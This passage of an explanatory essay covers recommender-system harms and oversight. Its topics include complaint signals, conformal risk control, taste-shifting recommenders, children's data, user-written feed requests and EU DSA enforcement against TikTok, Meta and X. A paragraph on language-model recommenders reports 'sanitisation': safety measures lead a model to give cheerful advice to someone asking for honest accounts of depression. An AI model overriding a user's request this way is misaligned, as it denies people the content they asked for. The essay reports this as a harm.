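*You Don't Bring Me Flowers* (De Toni, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) studied a month of 2022 records from Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video service, including presses of the "Do not recommend" and "Report" buttons. Viewing patterns were much the same for videos that users reported and those they did not, with many people skipping a video at once and others watching to the end. A model that predicts watch time will therefore learn little about what users would rather not see, which makes watch time a poor substitute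 for asking them.

Explicit complaints are much more informative but very scarce. About 29% of the sampled users complained about at least one video during the month. Of these, 60% complained about fewer than one in 1,000 videos they saw, and more than 95% about fewer than one in 100. They watched about 7,400 videos each on average, so someone who complains about one in 1,000 supplies about seven labels a month alongside thousands of viewing records. De Toni and colleagues suggest that the complaint buttons take too many taps and that people often skip what they dislike instead.

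About 8% of the users they studied saw a video again even after reporting it. The European Commission reached a similar preliminary conclusion about TikTok in 2026, finding that the algorithm continues to put viewing time ahead of users' stated wish to see less of something, according to Qazinform's *TikTok faces EU scrutiny over harmful ‘rabbit hole’ recommendations*. TikTok called several of the Commission's statements "fundamentally inaccurate" and said it gives users direct control, according to NDTV Profit's *EU Escalates TikTok Probe Over Algorithmic Rabbit Holes*. The company can still contest the evidence.

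Surveys reach people who never press a button, but those who answer may differ from those who do not. If 700 of a video's 1,000 viewers are glad they watched it and 300 regret it, a survey answered by 5% of the glad viewers and 20% of the regretful ones will produce 35 favourable answers and 60 unfavourable ones. The service would then wrongly conclude that most viewers regret watching. Dividing each count by that group's response rate would recover the true figures, but nobody knows those rates, because people who ignore a survey do not say how they felt. Engineers can also train a model on the few answers they have to predict everyone else's, but the predictions again have to rely on the behaviour logs.

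The Commission suggested that TikTok could stop using viewing time as a signal. This would remove the incentive to recommend whatever people find hard to stop watching, but also a signal that sometimes protects them, since a quick skip is the only objection most users ever make. De Toni and colleagues propose very short viewing as an early indicator of harmful or unwanted content. Their own figures suggest it would be a weak indicator, because 21% of all the interactions they recorded involved no watch time, while only a tiny fraction led to a report. A service could use skips to reduce a topic without using long viewing to increase it, which would keep most of the benefit. Resistance is likely to be commercial, because a company that earns money from attention has little reason to give up its best measure of it. Martin (2026), in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’*,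 reports that a Commission official told journalists the investigation was "addressing a business model".

### Putting a ceiling on unwanted recommendations

Complaints are too rare to train a good model, but there may be enough of them to check one. De Toni and colleagues use them this way, with a statistical method called conformal risk control. The method leaves the existing recommender unchanged and adds a filter that limits the share of recommended items that users will flag as unwanted.

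The service first chooses a ceiling, α, for example 5%. It sets aside records of what users saw and flagged, and does not train the model on them. It then removes every item that scores below a threshold, λ, and measures what share of the remaining recommendations users had flagged. As the threshold rises, fewer items survive, and the method assumes that the flagged share does not rise. The service picks the lowest threshold that satisfies

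(n ÷ (n + 1)) × flagged share at λ + 1 ÷ (n + 1) ≤ α

where *n* is the number of cases in the set-aside records. The extra terms are a safety margin for small samples. With 99 cases and a ceiling of 5%, the measured share has to be about 4.0% or less, while with 999 cases 4.9% is enough. If future users resemble those in the records, the expected share of flagged items will then stay below the ceiling, whatever model produced the scores. The guarantee concerns the average across users, so some people may still see much more unwanted material than α.

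A filter that only removes items can leave the user with an empty feed. If the item a user would flag has the highest score, the filter must remove everything else before it gets to that item. De Toni and colleagues therefore replace the removed items with videos that the user has already watched for some minimum time and did not flag.

They tested both versions on the Kuaishou data, with about 5,700 users, 118,000 videos and lists of 20 recommendations. Four models supplied the scores. In every case, the share of unwanted videos was at or below the target. As the target became stricter, removal made the rankings much worse. Replacement preserved more of their quality, but both versions lost some new videos that users would have wanted. Eliminating unwanted videos completely meant removing or replacing the entire list.

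When the researchers allowed any previously seen video as a replacement, the guarantee failed, because users had skipped some of these videos the first time and reported them the second. Requiring some watch time on the first viewing restored the guarantee. Two of the four models had learned from complaints as well as favourable responses, but they needed more replacements than the other two to meet the same target, probably because there were too few complaints to learn from. Frequent complainers also had a disproportionate influence on the threshold, so other users lost more recommendations than necessary. A separate threshold for each user would help, but most users complain too rarely for a service to calculate one.

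This is good evidence, at least on the one dataset available, that a service can keep a promise about complaints, but it does not show that the method limits harm. A person with an eating disorder who watches dieting videos and never flags them would have a feed with no unwanted items. The replacements would make matters worse, because the method treats any video the user watched without complaint as safe, including the dieting videos. Choosing replacements from a list curated by people, a possibility De Toni and colleagues mention, would avoid this problem.

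### When recommendations change what people want

The discussion so far has treated the user's tastes as fixed while the data about them improved. Chee and colleagues, from Cornell, Northeastern University and Meta, asked what happens when recommendations change those tastes. In their model, the recommender never suggests anything harmful, as if eligibility rules worked perfectly. Users either accept a recommendation or search for something themselves, which can lead them to harmful material elsewhere.

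The recommender tries to gain clicks and reduce harm:

objective = P(click) − λ × P(harm)

Here λ is how heavily the designers penalise harm. Harm can happen only when the user ignores the recommendations, so P(harm) = (1 − P(click)) × *h*, where *h* is the chance that a user's own search ends in harmful material. If tastes are fixed, *h* is fixed too, and the objective becomes

objective = (1 + λ*h*) × P(click) − λ*h*

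This rises with P(click) whatever the value of λ, so however large the designers make the penalty, the best policy is still to recommend whatever people are most likely to click. A company could then truthfully say that it had included harm in its objective, even though this had no effect on its recommendations.

The result is different if people come to like what they consume. In the model, a user's taste at each step is a mixture of their original taste, their current taste and the item they have just chosen. A film that wins the most clicks today may move someone towards films that the service would never recommend but that are easy to find elsewhere, which increases *h*. A better policy recommends things that users will learn to enjoy and that are further from the harmful material. Chee and colleagues prove that the obvious way to search for such a policy can perform arbitrarily badly.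 It alternates between choosing the best recommendations for current tastes and working out how tastes would settle, so each round leaves out the effect of its own recommendations. Their alternative calculates how a change in policy would alter the final tastes, and improves the policy and those tastes together.

The researchers tested the method on five film genres, with 100 films and 100 user profiles each, drawn from real ratings. A film counted as harmful if parental guidance on the film website IMDb rated it "severe" in any category, such as violence or profanity. For science fiction, the policy that assumed fixed tastes led to harmful choices 5.4% of the time and clicks 75% of the time. The new method reduced harmful choices to 3.7% and raised clicks to 81%. In fantasy, it barely differed from the alternating method. The paper's headline improvement of up to 77% is relative to random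 recommendations, which no company would use.

The researchers took these users' starting tastes from data and simulated the rest, including what they watched, with the same equations that the method was built to exploit. This gave the method an advantage that it would not have in practice. The default settings also assumed that harmless films change tastes twice as strongly as harmful ones, and the advantage shrank when harmful films had a stronger effect. Ordinary logs don't show how strong these effects really are. To measure them, a service would have to vary what it recommends over months and observe how people's choices change, which is an experiment in shaping tastes. Chee and colleagues acknowledge that other researchers consider such shifts a possible form of manipulation. A service that steers people away from self-harm material would be hard to object to, but an advertiser could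 use the same method.

### Limits on children's data

A service can also decline to collect or use some data, and the case for doing so is strongest for data about children. If a system does not record how long a 14-year-old pauses on each video, it cannot learn which insecurities keep her watching, but it also cannot detect that her feed has filled with videos about self-harm. This suggests limiting how the data is used rather than banning its collection completely, so that the service may use a child's viewing history to limit repetition but not to increase watching. It is harder for outsiders to check that a service follows such a rule than to check that it holds no data.

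Regulators have not yet settled what the law allows. In March 2025 the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the United Kingdom's data protection regulator, opened an investigation into TikTok's use of children's data in its recommender systems, according to BusinessCloud. It formally demanded details of how TikTok processes the data of 13- to 17-year-olds, and TikTok appealed against the demand. Luck reports in *TikTok to pay £12.7m fine over child data concerns* that the appeal stalled the investigation until TikTok withdrew it. The ICO can now continue, according to Cybernews' *TikTok taps out in UK child privacy battle, accepts $16.8M fine*, but it has not yet ruled on recommenders in this case. The ICO also asked Meta in December 2025 about children's data in Instagram's recommender systems, according to the ICO's *Open letter issued to tech firms to strengthen age checks* (2026).

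The £12.7 million fine that TikTok agreed to pay at the same time concerned younger children and an earlier period, from May 2018 to July 2020. The ICO estimated that up to 1.75 million British children under 13 used TikTok in 2020 despite its minimum age. TikTok disagrees with the decision and says it has since introduced many protections for young users. Cybernews reports that the Upper Tribunal rejected TikTok's argument that it processed the data for "artistic purposes".

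Under-age accounts also damage the data. A ten-year-old who claims to be 20 receives an adult's feed, and the model is trained on her responses as if they came from a young adult. A rule that excludes children's records will miss hers. In October 2026 the ICO (2026) urged platforms to introduce suitable age checks immediately, but also said that the checks must keep people's information safe. A service may have to collect more information about every user's age to reduce what it collects about children.

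A service that excludes all children's records still has to choose what to show children. A model trained only on adults' data may suit them badly, and a list of the most popular videos could be worse. The service could let children choose from topics that staff have checked, or let them reset their recommendations. *You've Changed. Shouldn't Your Algorithm?* (Trattner, 2026) reports that the European Commission's 2025 guidelines on protecting minors recommend complete and permanent feed resets, and feedback controls that take effect quickly and last. The guidelines are voluntary, but the Commission considers them when it assesses whether services comply with the law.

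### Language models and written instructions

Services increasingly use language models to label items, interpret users' interests and rank results, as X does with the Grok labels described earlier. This makes it much cheaper to label content by meaning instead of by popularity, but it also brings in faults from the models' training data. Herlihy and colleagues at Pinterest review evidence that language models may favour items that appeared often in their training data, and that the order in which items are presented can affect how the models rank them. Language models used to judge quality may also give higher scores to longer answers or to text they wrote themselves. If a service replaces human raters with a language model, its recommender could learn to promote machine-written posts, which would then supply more of the data for the next model.

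Some of these faults concern people rather than items. In one study that Herlihy and colleagues describe, names associated with Black Americans led a language-model recommender to suggest cheaper restaurants. As with Netflix's thumbnails, leaving race out of the log would not have prevented this. The Pinterest team also warn of "sanitisation", a harm that safety measures can themselves cause. It can arise when a user's request conflicts with the designer's aims or the model's own tendencies. For example, someone who asks for honest accounts of depression might get cheerful advice about sleep and exercise.

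Language models also let users say what they want to see. In October 2026 Meta introduced "Your Algorithm" on Facebook, which lets people describe in their own words what they want more or less of in their feed and in Reels, its short videos. WAM's *Meta introduces new feature to customise suggested Facebook content* (2026) reports that language models interpret these descriptions. ETV Bharat's *Facebook ने पेश किया Your Algorithm फीचर* (2026) reports that users can also mark a post as interesting or not, and that Meta may then ask what they liked or disliked about it.

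A written request can be much more precise than a click. "Keep my local newspaper, but show me fewer disaster videos" separates a source from a subject, which watch time cannot do reliably. Viewing records also show what someone paid attention to, but not why. Trattner, who researches news recommenders, gives the example of someone who reads intensively about an illness for two weeks while a friend awaits test results. The reader loses interest once the results turn out to be reassuring, but the feed may keep recommending articles about the illness.

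However, Meta combines the written requests with its existing signals, so a request does not necessarily override behaviour. If somebody asks for no more disaster videos and then watches one to the end, the system has to weigh the request against the viewing. Trattner argues that an explicit pause or removal should last for its stated period unless the user deliberately changes it, while the effect of a softer request to "show less" may change with later behaviour. This distinction seems right, particularly for people who ask for help because they cannot stop watching something. Treating their later viewing as a change of mind would defeat the request, because that viewing is the problem they reported.

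Services differ on how long a request lasts. On Threads, another Meta service, people can write a "Dear Algo" post that changes their feed for three days, according to PPC Land's *Meta lets Threads users boss the algorithm around for three days*. That suits somebody following a football tournament but is far too short for somebody avoiding videos about alcohol. These posts are also public, so a person avoiding alcohol videos would have to tell strangers about the difficulty to get three days of relief. Even a private request can reveal more to the company than months of viewing, so its use should be limited in the same way as other sensitive data. Services also need an eligibility rule that overrides requests for harmful content, such as extreme diets, even when the user has stated the preference clearly.

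Users of very large platforms in the European Union can already choose a feed that does not rely on profiling, but many people want a personal feed with particular things left out. Trattner suggests two fairly easy tests of whether they get one: whether an excluded topic returns before the agreed date, and whether "show less" reduces how often a topic appears compared with a suitable baseline. Neither test covers people who never open the settings, and he accepts that they still need safe defaults.

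## The case for accountability to outsiders, and its record so far

Reviewers, raters and the engineers who clean training data all work for the company that owns the feed. Most social media companies earn money mainly from advertising. Isola (2026), in *How Have Platforms Addressed Addictive Design Under the DSA*, points out that the features regulators treat as risks also sustain the business, because longer sessions bring more advertisements and more data for targeting them. An engineer may find that giving replies less weight would make a feed less hostile, but a manager with a target for viewing time may decide whether to adopt the change. Supporters of outside accountability conclude that employees, however conscientious, should not be the only check. They want outsiders to have enough information to discover harm and enough power to make the company reduce it.

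TikTok once tested a change meant to stop its feed from repeating harmful subjects, and withheld it from a control group of about 10% of its users. Martin describes an internal review, reported by Bloomberg, which found that Chase Nasca was in that group. Nasca took his own life in February 2022, at 16, after viewing a stream of content about sadness and suicide. Nobody can know whether the change would have helped him, and a control group is a sound way to test a safeguard. But TikTok alone decided who would go without this one, whereas a hospital running a similar trial would first need an ethics committee's approval. Outsiders learned of TikTok's decision years later.

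Companies sometimes act before a law compels them. YouTube began demoting borderline videos in 2019, three years before the European Union adopted its current rules. Companies are most likely to act early when a harm embarrasses them or frightens advertisers, and less likely when the behaviour that causes the harm also earns them money, such as a teenager scrolling past midnight.

### What the Digital Services Act requires

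The Digital Services Act (DSA) is the EU's main attempt to give outsiders information and power. The EU adopted it in 2022, and it has applied in full since February 2024. Its heaviest duties fall on platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

Article 27, which Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)* reproduces, covers smaller platforms too. A platform must explain in its terms and conditions, in plain language, the main parameters of its recommender and any options for users to change them. It must give the most significant criteria and the reasons for their relative importance, but the article does not require it to publish the weights. In the earlier example, the insult outranks the gardening tips when a reply counts ten times as much as a like, but not when it counts twice as much. "Replies count for more than likes" accurately describes both settings,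 so a user who reads it cannot tell which post will come first.

Under Article 34 of the text published by the Council of the European Union (2022), the largest services must also assess their own "systemic risks" at least once a year, and before they launch any feature likely to have a critical impact on those risks. The risks include illegal content and harm to fundamental rights, elections, public health, children and people's mental wellbeing. The assessment must consider how the recommender's design and the company's use of data contribute to them. The company must keep the supporting documents for at least three years and give them to regulators on request.

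Article 35 then requires "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against the risks, which can include testing and adapting recommender systems, speeding up moderation and strengthening internal supervision. These duties can cover a feed that does harm even if every video in it is lawful. During a serious threat to public security or health, the Commission can also order a platform to take effective measures for up to three months, but the platform chooses which ones.

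However, each company writes its own assessment and chooses its own categories. Isola compared the reports that TikTok, Facebook and Instagram produced between 2023 and 2025. TikTok's 2023 report identified ten risks but did not mention excessive use. In 2024, after the Commission opened an investigation, TikTok added online wellbeing as a risk and listed measures such as a default 60-minute screen-time setting for minors. Its 2025 report renamed the risk and added specialist teams, but otherwise changed the measures little. The Facebook and Instagram reports do not list wellbeing as a separate risk, because Meta considers it relevant to all the others.

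Isola calls much of this compliance "largely symbolic". The timing of TikTok's additions suggests that an investigation can quickly influence what a company writes down and which tools it offers. But a screen-time reminder only interrupts viewing, and the user can dismiss it and return to the same videos.

The Act requires human judgement most clearly in its rules on complaints. Article 20 gives people a right to complain when a platform removes or demotes their posts, and suitably qualified staff, not software alone, must supervise the decision on the complaint. This mainly protects people who post, because a viewer whose feed fills with dieting videos has no individual decision to challenge. The right also does not guarantee a good procedure. In October 2025 the Commission preliminarily found that Facebook and Instagram lacked a sufficiently robust appeals system, according to EUobserver's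 *TikTok and Meta breaching the DSA, EU Commission finds*.

### The right to a feed without profiling

Article 38 requires very large platforms to offer, for each recommender, at least one option that does not rely on profiling, which means the automated analysis of personal data to evaluate or predict things such as a person's interests. A feed of posts from followed accounts, sorted by time, meets this requirement. A list of the most-watched videos in a country would probably meet it too, because the article restricts the use of personal data but still lets companies rank content by engagement.

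Amazon challenged this duty in *Amazon EU Sàrl v Commission* (2025), asking the EU's General Court to annul its designation as a very large platform or, failing that, to release it from having to offer the non-profiled option. The court dismissed the action, so Amazon still has to offer it.

Most disputes concern how easily people can find the option. Article 27 also requires services to let users choose between feeds at any time, using a control they can reach directly and easily from where recommendations appear. In October 2025, in *Bits of Freedom v Meta*, the Amsterdam District Court called the design of Facebook and Instagram a "serious infringement of the autonomy" of their users. Facebook had labelled its non-profiled version "Feeds" without explaining what that meant.

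EDRi's *Complaint Against Google Ireland Ltd* (2026) makes a similar accusation about YouTube. EDRi, an association of digital rights groups, examined YouTube's website and apps in February 2026 and complained to the Belgian regulator the following month. It says users can get non-profiled recommendations only by switching off YouTube History and losing their record of what they have watched. The account setup screens do not mention that a non-profiled feed exists or that switching off the history produces one, but they warn that switching it off will affect recommendations in other Google products. These are a campaign group's allegations rather than a regulator's findings.

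If the allegations are right, YouTube makes users give up an unrelated feature to exercise a legal right. Someone may want to find last week's cookery video again without letting it influence the next recommendation. Even small obstacles can greatly reduce how many people use an option. If a million users want a non-profiled feed and half give up at each of three confusing screens, 125,000 will get one.

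### What auditors and researchers can see

Article 37 requires very large platforms to pay for an independent audit at least once a year. An auditor is ineligible if, in the previous 12 months, it sold the company other services related to the matters under audit. It also cannot audit the company for more than ten years in a row or accept a fee that depends on the result. The company must provide all relevant data, open its premises and answer questions. The auditor then gives an opinion of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative" on each duty, and must explain which parts, if any, it could not audit.

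After anything other than a positive opinion, the auditor recommends changes and the company has a month to adopt a report on how it will respond. The company may reject a recommendation if it gives reasons and describes any alternative measures it has taken. An auditor can therefore document a failure but needs the Commission to compel a remedy. The audit also tests whether the company complies with the law, a narrower question than whether the feed harms anyone. An auditor can check the duty to explain ranking parameters by comparing the published explanation with the system, but checking the duty to reduce systemic risk requires deciding which measures count as "effective".

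An auditor with full access to a company's data can still depend on the company's view of the problem. Suppose 12 of the 20 videos in a user's feed encourage weight loss. The company's classifier labels five of them "fitness", four "food" and three "weight loss", and its safeguard allows no more than five videos on one subject. An auditor who checks the logs will find that the safeguard worked, because no label appears more than five times, but watching the videos would show that 60% of the feed encourages weight loss.

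The European Commission used something closer to the second approach when it investigated TikTok. Martin reports that its investigators analysed about 20,000 videos with help from psychologists, psychiatrists and specialists in system design. They also had internal documents and data, but one official said the testing "didn't really need access to the exact algorithm". Bekavac and Mayer, by contrast, could read much of the code in their study of X but not the working weights. Outsiders can often learn what a feed does by observing it, but they need internal records to learn why it does so, what the company knew and which alternatives it rejected.

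Annual audits have not prevented disputes over whether companies assess their risks properly. TikTok and Meta were both required to undergo audits, yet in 2026 the Commission preliminarily found that both had failed to assess the effects of their designs. If the Commission is right, either the auditors missed the problem or the companies did not adequately fix it after the auditors raised it.

Researchers can check both the companies and their auditors. *Regulating high-reach AI* explains that before the DSA, platforms' terms of service hampered independent research on the platforms' risks. Article 40 lets eligible researchers collect public data and gives vetted researchers a way to obtain internal data for studies of systemic risk. Verfassungsblog (2023) argued that this access would add a layer of scrutiny to risk assessments and audits, and that auditors could use the researchers' findings.

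So far, companies have often made it difficult for researchers to get data. In October 2025, the European Commission preliminarily found that neither TikTok nor Meta gave researchers adequate access, and in December it penalised X over access. Without independent figures from researchers, auditors have little to compare with a company's own figures, and regulators may take longer to notice when those are wrong.

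### Why the AI Act does not fill the gap

The EU's AI Act imposes a duty much closer to what engineers usually mean by human oversight. Under Article 14, providers of high-risk AI systems must design them so that people can understand the systems' limits, override their output and stop them. The people overseeing the systems must also remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when other evidence contradicts it.

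This duty does not apply to ordinary feed recommenders, such as those that rank videos, because the Act's list of high-risk uses does not include them. A system that targets job advertisements can count as high-risk, since recruitment is on the list. In 2023 the European Parliament proposed adding the recommenders of the largest social media platforms, but legislators left them out of the final law. In a section heading of a thesis on regulating recommenders, Fabbri asks whether their absence was "a Missed Opportunity".

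Inclusion might have achieved less than it seems. Since people cannot approve every ranking decision, a company would probably have met the duty with dashboards, alerts and a procedure for switching the system off. These would be useful, but they would not settle what the ranking should reward, a question a regulator can at least raise under the DSA's duties on systemic risk.

### Other approaches

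British law relies more on specific instructions than the DSA, whose wording is general. Under the Online Safety Act, Ofcom writes codes of practice with concrete measures, such as filtering children's feeds and the proposed hold on suspicious items described earlier. Companies can therefore tell more easily what compliance involves, but they can still resist.

In May 2026 Ofcom announced that it would supervise TikTok and YouTube more closely after both refused to significantly change the systems that choose what under-18s see, according to *TikTok, YouTube face extra scrutiny from UK's Ofcom over child safeguards brushoff* (Figueiredo, 2026). Ofcom was also examining Meta's answers about making feeds safer. Snap, Meta and Roblox had agreed to new protections against grooming. Digital Watch's *Ofcom says major platforms will introduce new child safety measures* reports that Snap, for example,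 will by default stop adult strangers from contacting children.

Companies agreed to limits on who may message a child more readily than to changes to the feed. Those limits don't affect how videos are ranked. Ofcom reported that 84% of children aged 8 to 12 used at least one of the five most popular services despite minimum age rules. It advised the government that if Parliament wanted Ofcom to make platforms enforce those rules, Parliament would need to provide a clearer legal basis. Closer supervision of TikTok and YouTube is a warning, not a finding that either broke the law.

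The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with more than 40 member states, took a different approach in an April 2026 recommendation. Bennett (2026), in *The Council of Europe Shows What Good Platform Regulation Looks Like*, says that the recommendation starts from the power of users and creators, whereas European and British law start from safety and corporate accountability. Under the recommendation, large platforms should support "middleware", software from another organisation that filters or reorders a feed on the user's behalf. Users should also have ways to seek redress collectively, and large platforms should cooperate with public-interest researchers. Bennett made minor contributions to the expert committee behind the text, so his assessment is not independent.

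The program that Li and colleagues tested on YouTube, which moved harmful videos down the list, is a simple form of middleware. Such tools address the conflict of interest directly, because whoever writes the ranking need not profit from longer viewing. But users have to trust another organisation with information about their feeds, and people who never choose a tool keep the company's ranking. The recommendation is also not binding, so platforms can refuse to cooperate.

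Some American states have focused on the default for children. New York's SAFE for Kids Act and California's SB 976, both enacted in 2024, restrict feeds based on a minor's data unless a parent consents. These laws are meant to protect even a child who never opens the settings, whereas European law gives users an alternative that they have to find. The protection depends on services identifying which users are children, and on parents not consenting just because their child pressures them.

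American courts can also impose costs. On 25 March 2026, a jury held Meta and YouTube liable for addictive features, according to Verfassungsblog's *Towards a Legal Concept of Digital Well-Being* (2026). TikTok had already avoided one trial by settling (Stokel-Walker, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*, 2026). TikTok later settled in Alabama too, but Commission officials said that settlement did not go as deeply into the recommender as their own case. A separate $400 million settlement by TikTok and ByteDance concerned children's privacy, so it is not evidence about feeds. Liability gives a company a financial reason to change a harmful design, but the jury does not have to say which ranking would be acceptable.

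### Enforcement up to November 2026

On 5 December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, its first fine under the DSA, after an investigation that had begun two years earlier, according to PBS's *EU fines Elon Musk's X 120 million euros* (2025). Pingen (2026), in *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision*, explains that the Commission objected to the paid blue checkmark, which deceived users and exposed them to scams, and to X's advertising archive, which was opaque and unreliable. The third ground was that X had prevented researchers from collecting data independently, according to European Audiovisual Observatory's *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act*. The decision did not concern how X ranks posts, although the checkmark has also been an input to its ranking.

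X argued that the checkmark finding interfered with its freedom to conduct a business. The Commission replied that the law could limit this freedom if the restriction was necessary and proportionate, as Isola recounts. X had 60 working days to say what it would do about the checkmark and 90 to submit a plan on advertising and data access, according to PPC Land's *European Commission fines X €120 million for transparency violations*.

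The cases that do concern recommenders are all at an earlier stage. In February 2026 the European Commission preliminarily found that TikTok's design was addictive, citing its infinite scrolling, autoplay, notifications and highly personalised recommender (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach*, 2026). It said TikTok had disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors spent on the app at night. It also considered the screen-time tools too easy to dismiss, and thought the parental controls required too much time and skill from parents. Computer Weekly reported that TikTok called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless" and promised to challenge them.

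In July the Commission reached similar preliminary findings about Facebook and Instagram. It suggested that Meta turn off autoplay and infinite scrolling by default and make its recommender "less engagement-oriented" (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach*, 2026). The Commission was still investigating separately whether the two services draw users into rabbit holes.

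The November findings on TikTok's "For You" feed dealt more directly with the ranking. Officials told journalists that EU regulators had never before directly challenged a major platform's engagement-based recommender. To test the effect of repetition, the investigators chose videos that broke neither the law nor TikTok's rules, including "what I eat in a day" videos. Martin reports that they concluded that TikTok's attempts to diversify the feed were ineffective, that refreshing it helped only briefly, and that the "not interested" button stopped working after a while. TikTok had identified some of these problems in its own assessments.

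Besides the changes to engagement signals discussed earlier, the Commission wants easier-to-find controls and regular testing of the algorithm, according to Society for Computers & Law's *TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed under scrutiny*. TikTok replied that the findings "distort our platform's architecture", as Cybernews' *EU finds TikTok’s recommendation algorithm in breach of DSA* reports.

| Date | Company | Subject | Status |
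|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | X | Checkmark, advertising archive, researchers' access | Non-compliance decision and fine |
| February 2026 | TikTok | Addictive design, including the recommender | Preliminary finding |
| May 2026 | TikTok and YouTube | Children's feeds in the UK | Closer supervision by Ofcom |
| July 2026 | Meta | Addictive design of Facebook and Instagram | Preliminary finding |
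| November 2026 | TikTok | Repetition in the "For You" feed | Preliminary finding |

A preliminary finding sets out the Commission's case. The company can then examine the evidence and reply, and the Commission consults a board of national regulators before deciding whether to confirm the breach. It can impose a fine, of up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover, only after confirming the breach. In X's case, about 17 months passed between the preliminary finding and the decision. At the same pace, the Commission would decide on the "For You" feed in April 2028, more than four years after it opened the investigation.

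Slow enforcement can make delay profitable. Suppose a safer ranking would cost a company 2% of its revenue each year, and the company expects a 50% chance of the maximum fine after four years. By waiting, it saves 8% of a year's revenue against an expected fine of 3%. The Commission can also impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover on a company that defies a final decision. These would cost more than the safer ranking, so the company would have reason to adopt it. Before a final decision, the pressure has to come from lawsuits, bad publicity and the company's wish to settle.

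### Whether the findings will survive in court

Julian Morgan argues in Verfassungsblog's *Press-Release Governance* (2026) that the July findings against Meta rest on uncertain law. A public authority may punish a company only under a rule that made sufficiently clear what the company had to do. Articles 34 and 35 do not define addictive design or mention autoplay, and the Commission has not used its power to issue guidelines on the subject, although it has published some on protecting minors. Morgan accepts that compulsive use is a serious harm. He sees the preliminary findings mainly as the start of a negotiation, in which the company may offer voluntary changes to avoid years of litigation.

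In a case about advertising in May 2025, TikTok made a related complaint that the Commission was giving guidance through preliminary findings instead of clear public guidelines (Libertatea, *Comisia Europeană acuză TikTok că încălcă regulile privind publicitatea digitală*). If the courts agree, the Commission could lose even where it has good evidence of harm.

The objection is stronger against a demand to turn off autoplay than against the "For You" findings. Article 34 mentions both recommender design and mental wellbeing, and Article 35 lists adapting recommender systems as a possible remedy. TikTok therefore had reason to expect that it might have to change its feed, though it could hardly have predicted from the text that the Commission would suggest it stop using viewing time as a signal. The Commission has proposed a more explicit law, the KIDS Act, which would stop platforms from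 relying solely on engagement signals when they recommend content to children. This would make the duty easier to enforce, but TikTok could also cite the proposal to argue that existing law does not contain that duty.

Outsiders with power over platforms also need checks on that power. According to Computer Weekly's report on the TikTok case, a US congressional committee accused the Commission in early 2026 of pressing platforms to change their moderation rules worldwide. Commission officials say the "For You" case is not about removing content. Still, a regulator that influences which lawful videos people see has power over speech, and could misuse it.

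Publishing the evidence would help outsiders judge whether that has happened. Nearly a month after the February announcement, the Commission had not released the TikTok findings themselves, according to Verfassungsblog (2026). The Commission also keeps secret how it tests the "For You" feed, so that platforms cannot prepare for the tests. TikTok can inspect the evidence against it, but independent researchers cannot yet repeat the tests. The Commission could release older tests once it has replaced them.

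### Whether any feed has changed

Outside pressure has produced some definite changes. Very large platforms began to offer non-profiled feeds in 2023 because the DSA required them. Euronews' *TikTok's addictive design breaches EU law, Commission says* (2026) reports that TikTok agreed to publish the full content of advertisements in a more up-to-date archive. The Commission made the commitments binding in December 2025. In an earlier case, which ended in August 2024, TikTok made a binding commitment to withdraw its rewards programme permanently from the EU and not to launch a replacement that would get round the withdrawal. The programme had been running in a simplified app in France and Spain.

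None of these changes altered the ranking that most users see by default, and the evidence that this ranking has improved is weak. According to Computer Weekly, Amnesty International found that TikTok continued to show vulnerable users content that normalised self-harm and despair, despite safeguards the company had announced since 2024. Ofcom's surveys found little change in children's exposure to such content, though they could miss a fall in how often each child saw it. Neither source can show what the feeds would have contained without outside pressure. A safeguard might have reduced exposure, but growth in the amount of harmful material on the service could have hidden the effect.

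Regulators could settle this with the method TikTok used in its own trial, but under outside supervision. When a company introduced a safer ranking, a small, randomly chosen group of users would keep the old one for a few weeks, and the company would give regulators and researchers the results for both groups. Suppose users see an average of 20 harmful videos a month with the old ranking and 16 with the new one, with a standard deviation of 30 in each group. With 10,000 people in each group, the standard error of the difference is about 0.4, so a gap of four would be very unlikely to arise by chance.

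On a service with a billion users, a 10% control group would contain 100 million people, far more than this test needs. Measuring rare outcomes such as hospital admissions would require larger groups than measuring exposure, as well as links to medical records and much stricter privacy safeguards. If the trial measured only exposure, an outside ethics committee could limit it to adult volunteers and stop it as soon as the difference was clear.

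## The case that human oversight gives false assurance

Human review, data curation and outside accountability all depend on somebody noticing a harm and being able to stop it. Sceptics doubt that this happens often enough to rely on. They argue that the people assigned to oversee an automated system usually lack the time, information, authority or incentive to correct it, yet their presence persuades managers, legislators and the public that the system is safe. They also argue that when the system fails, the overseers take the blame for decisions other people made.

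Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined research on how people work with algorithms in government and elsewhere. Most of it suggested that people cannot reliably protect the public from an algorithm's errors, biases and inflexibility. Green also argued that policies requiring oversight give agencies a false sense of security when they adopt algorithms, and make vendors and policymakers less accountable for the harm that follows.

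This evidence applies imperfectly to recommender systems. A government official typically sees one person's file next to the algorithm's recommendation, but nobody reviews the individual ranking decisions that fill a feed. The closest equivalent is a reviewer who receives a video that software has already flagged, and who may be inclined to accept the flag. Green's argument applies less directly to raters who score sample videos without seeing a software-generated rating, or to a manager who decides how much a reply should count in the ranking.

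### What overseers may lack

Social media reviewers often have only seconds to judge an item that software has flagged, according to *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a paper by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data. In the earlier example, reviewing 24,400 flagged videos a day at two minutes each took about 100 eight-hour shifts. If the company paid for only 50 shifts, reviewers would have just under a minute per video. The company could still truthfully report that a person had reviewed every flagged video.

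More time would not help reviewers who lack the right information, such as how many dieting videos a viewer has already seen that evening.

Overseers can also have formal powers that they cannot use in practice. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish employment offices used an algorithm to sort jobseekers into three groups, which determined how much support they received. Advisers could override the algorithm, but the EDPS describes excessive workloads, too little training and unclear guidelines on when to do so. Some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from above.

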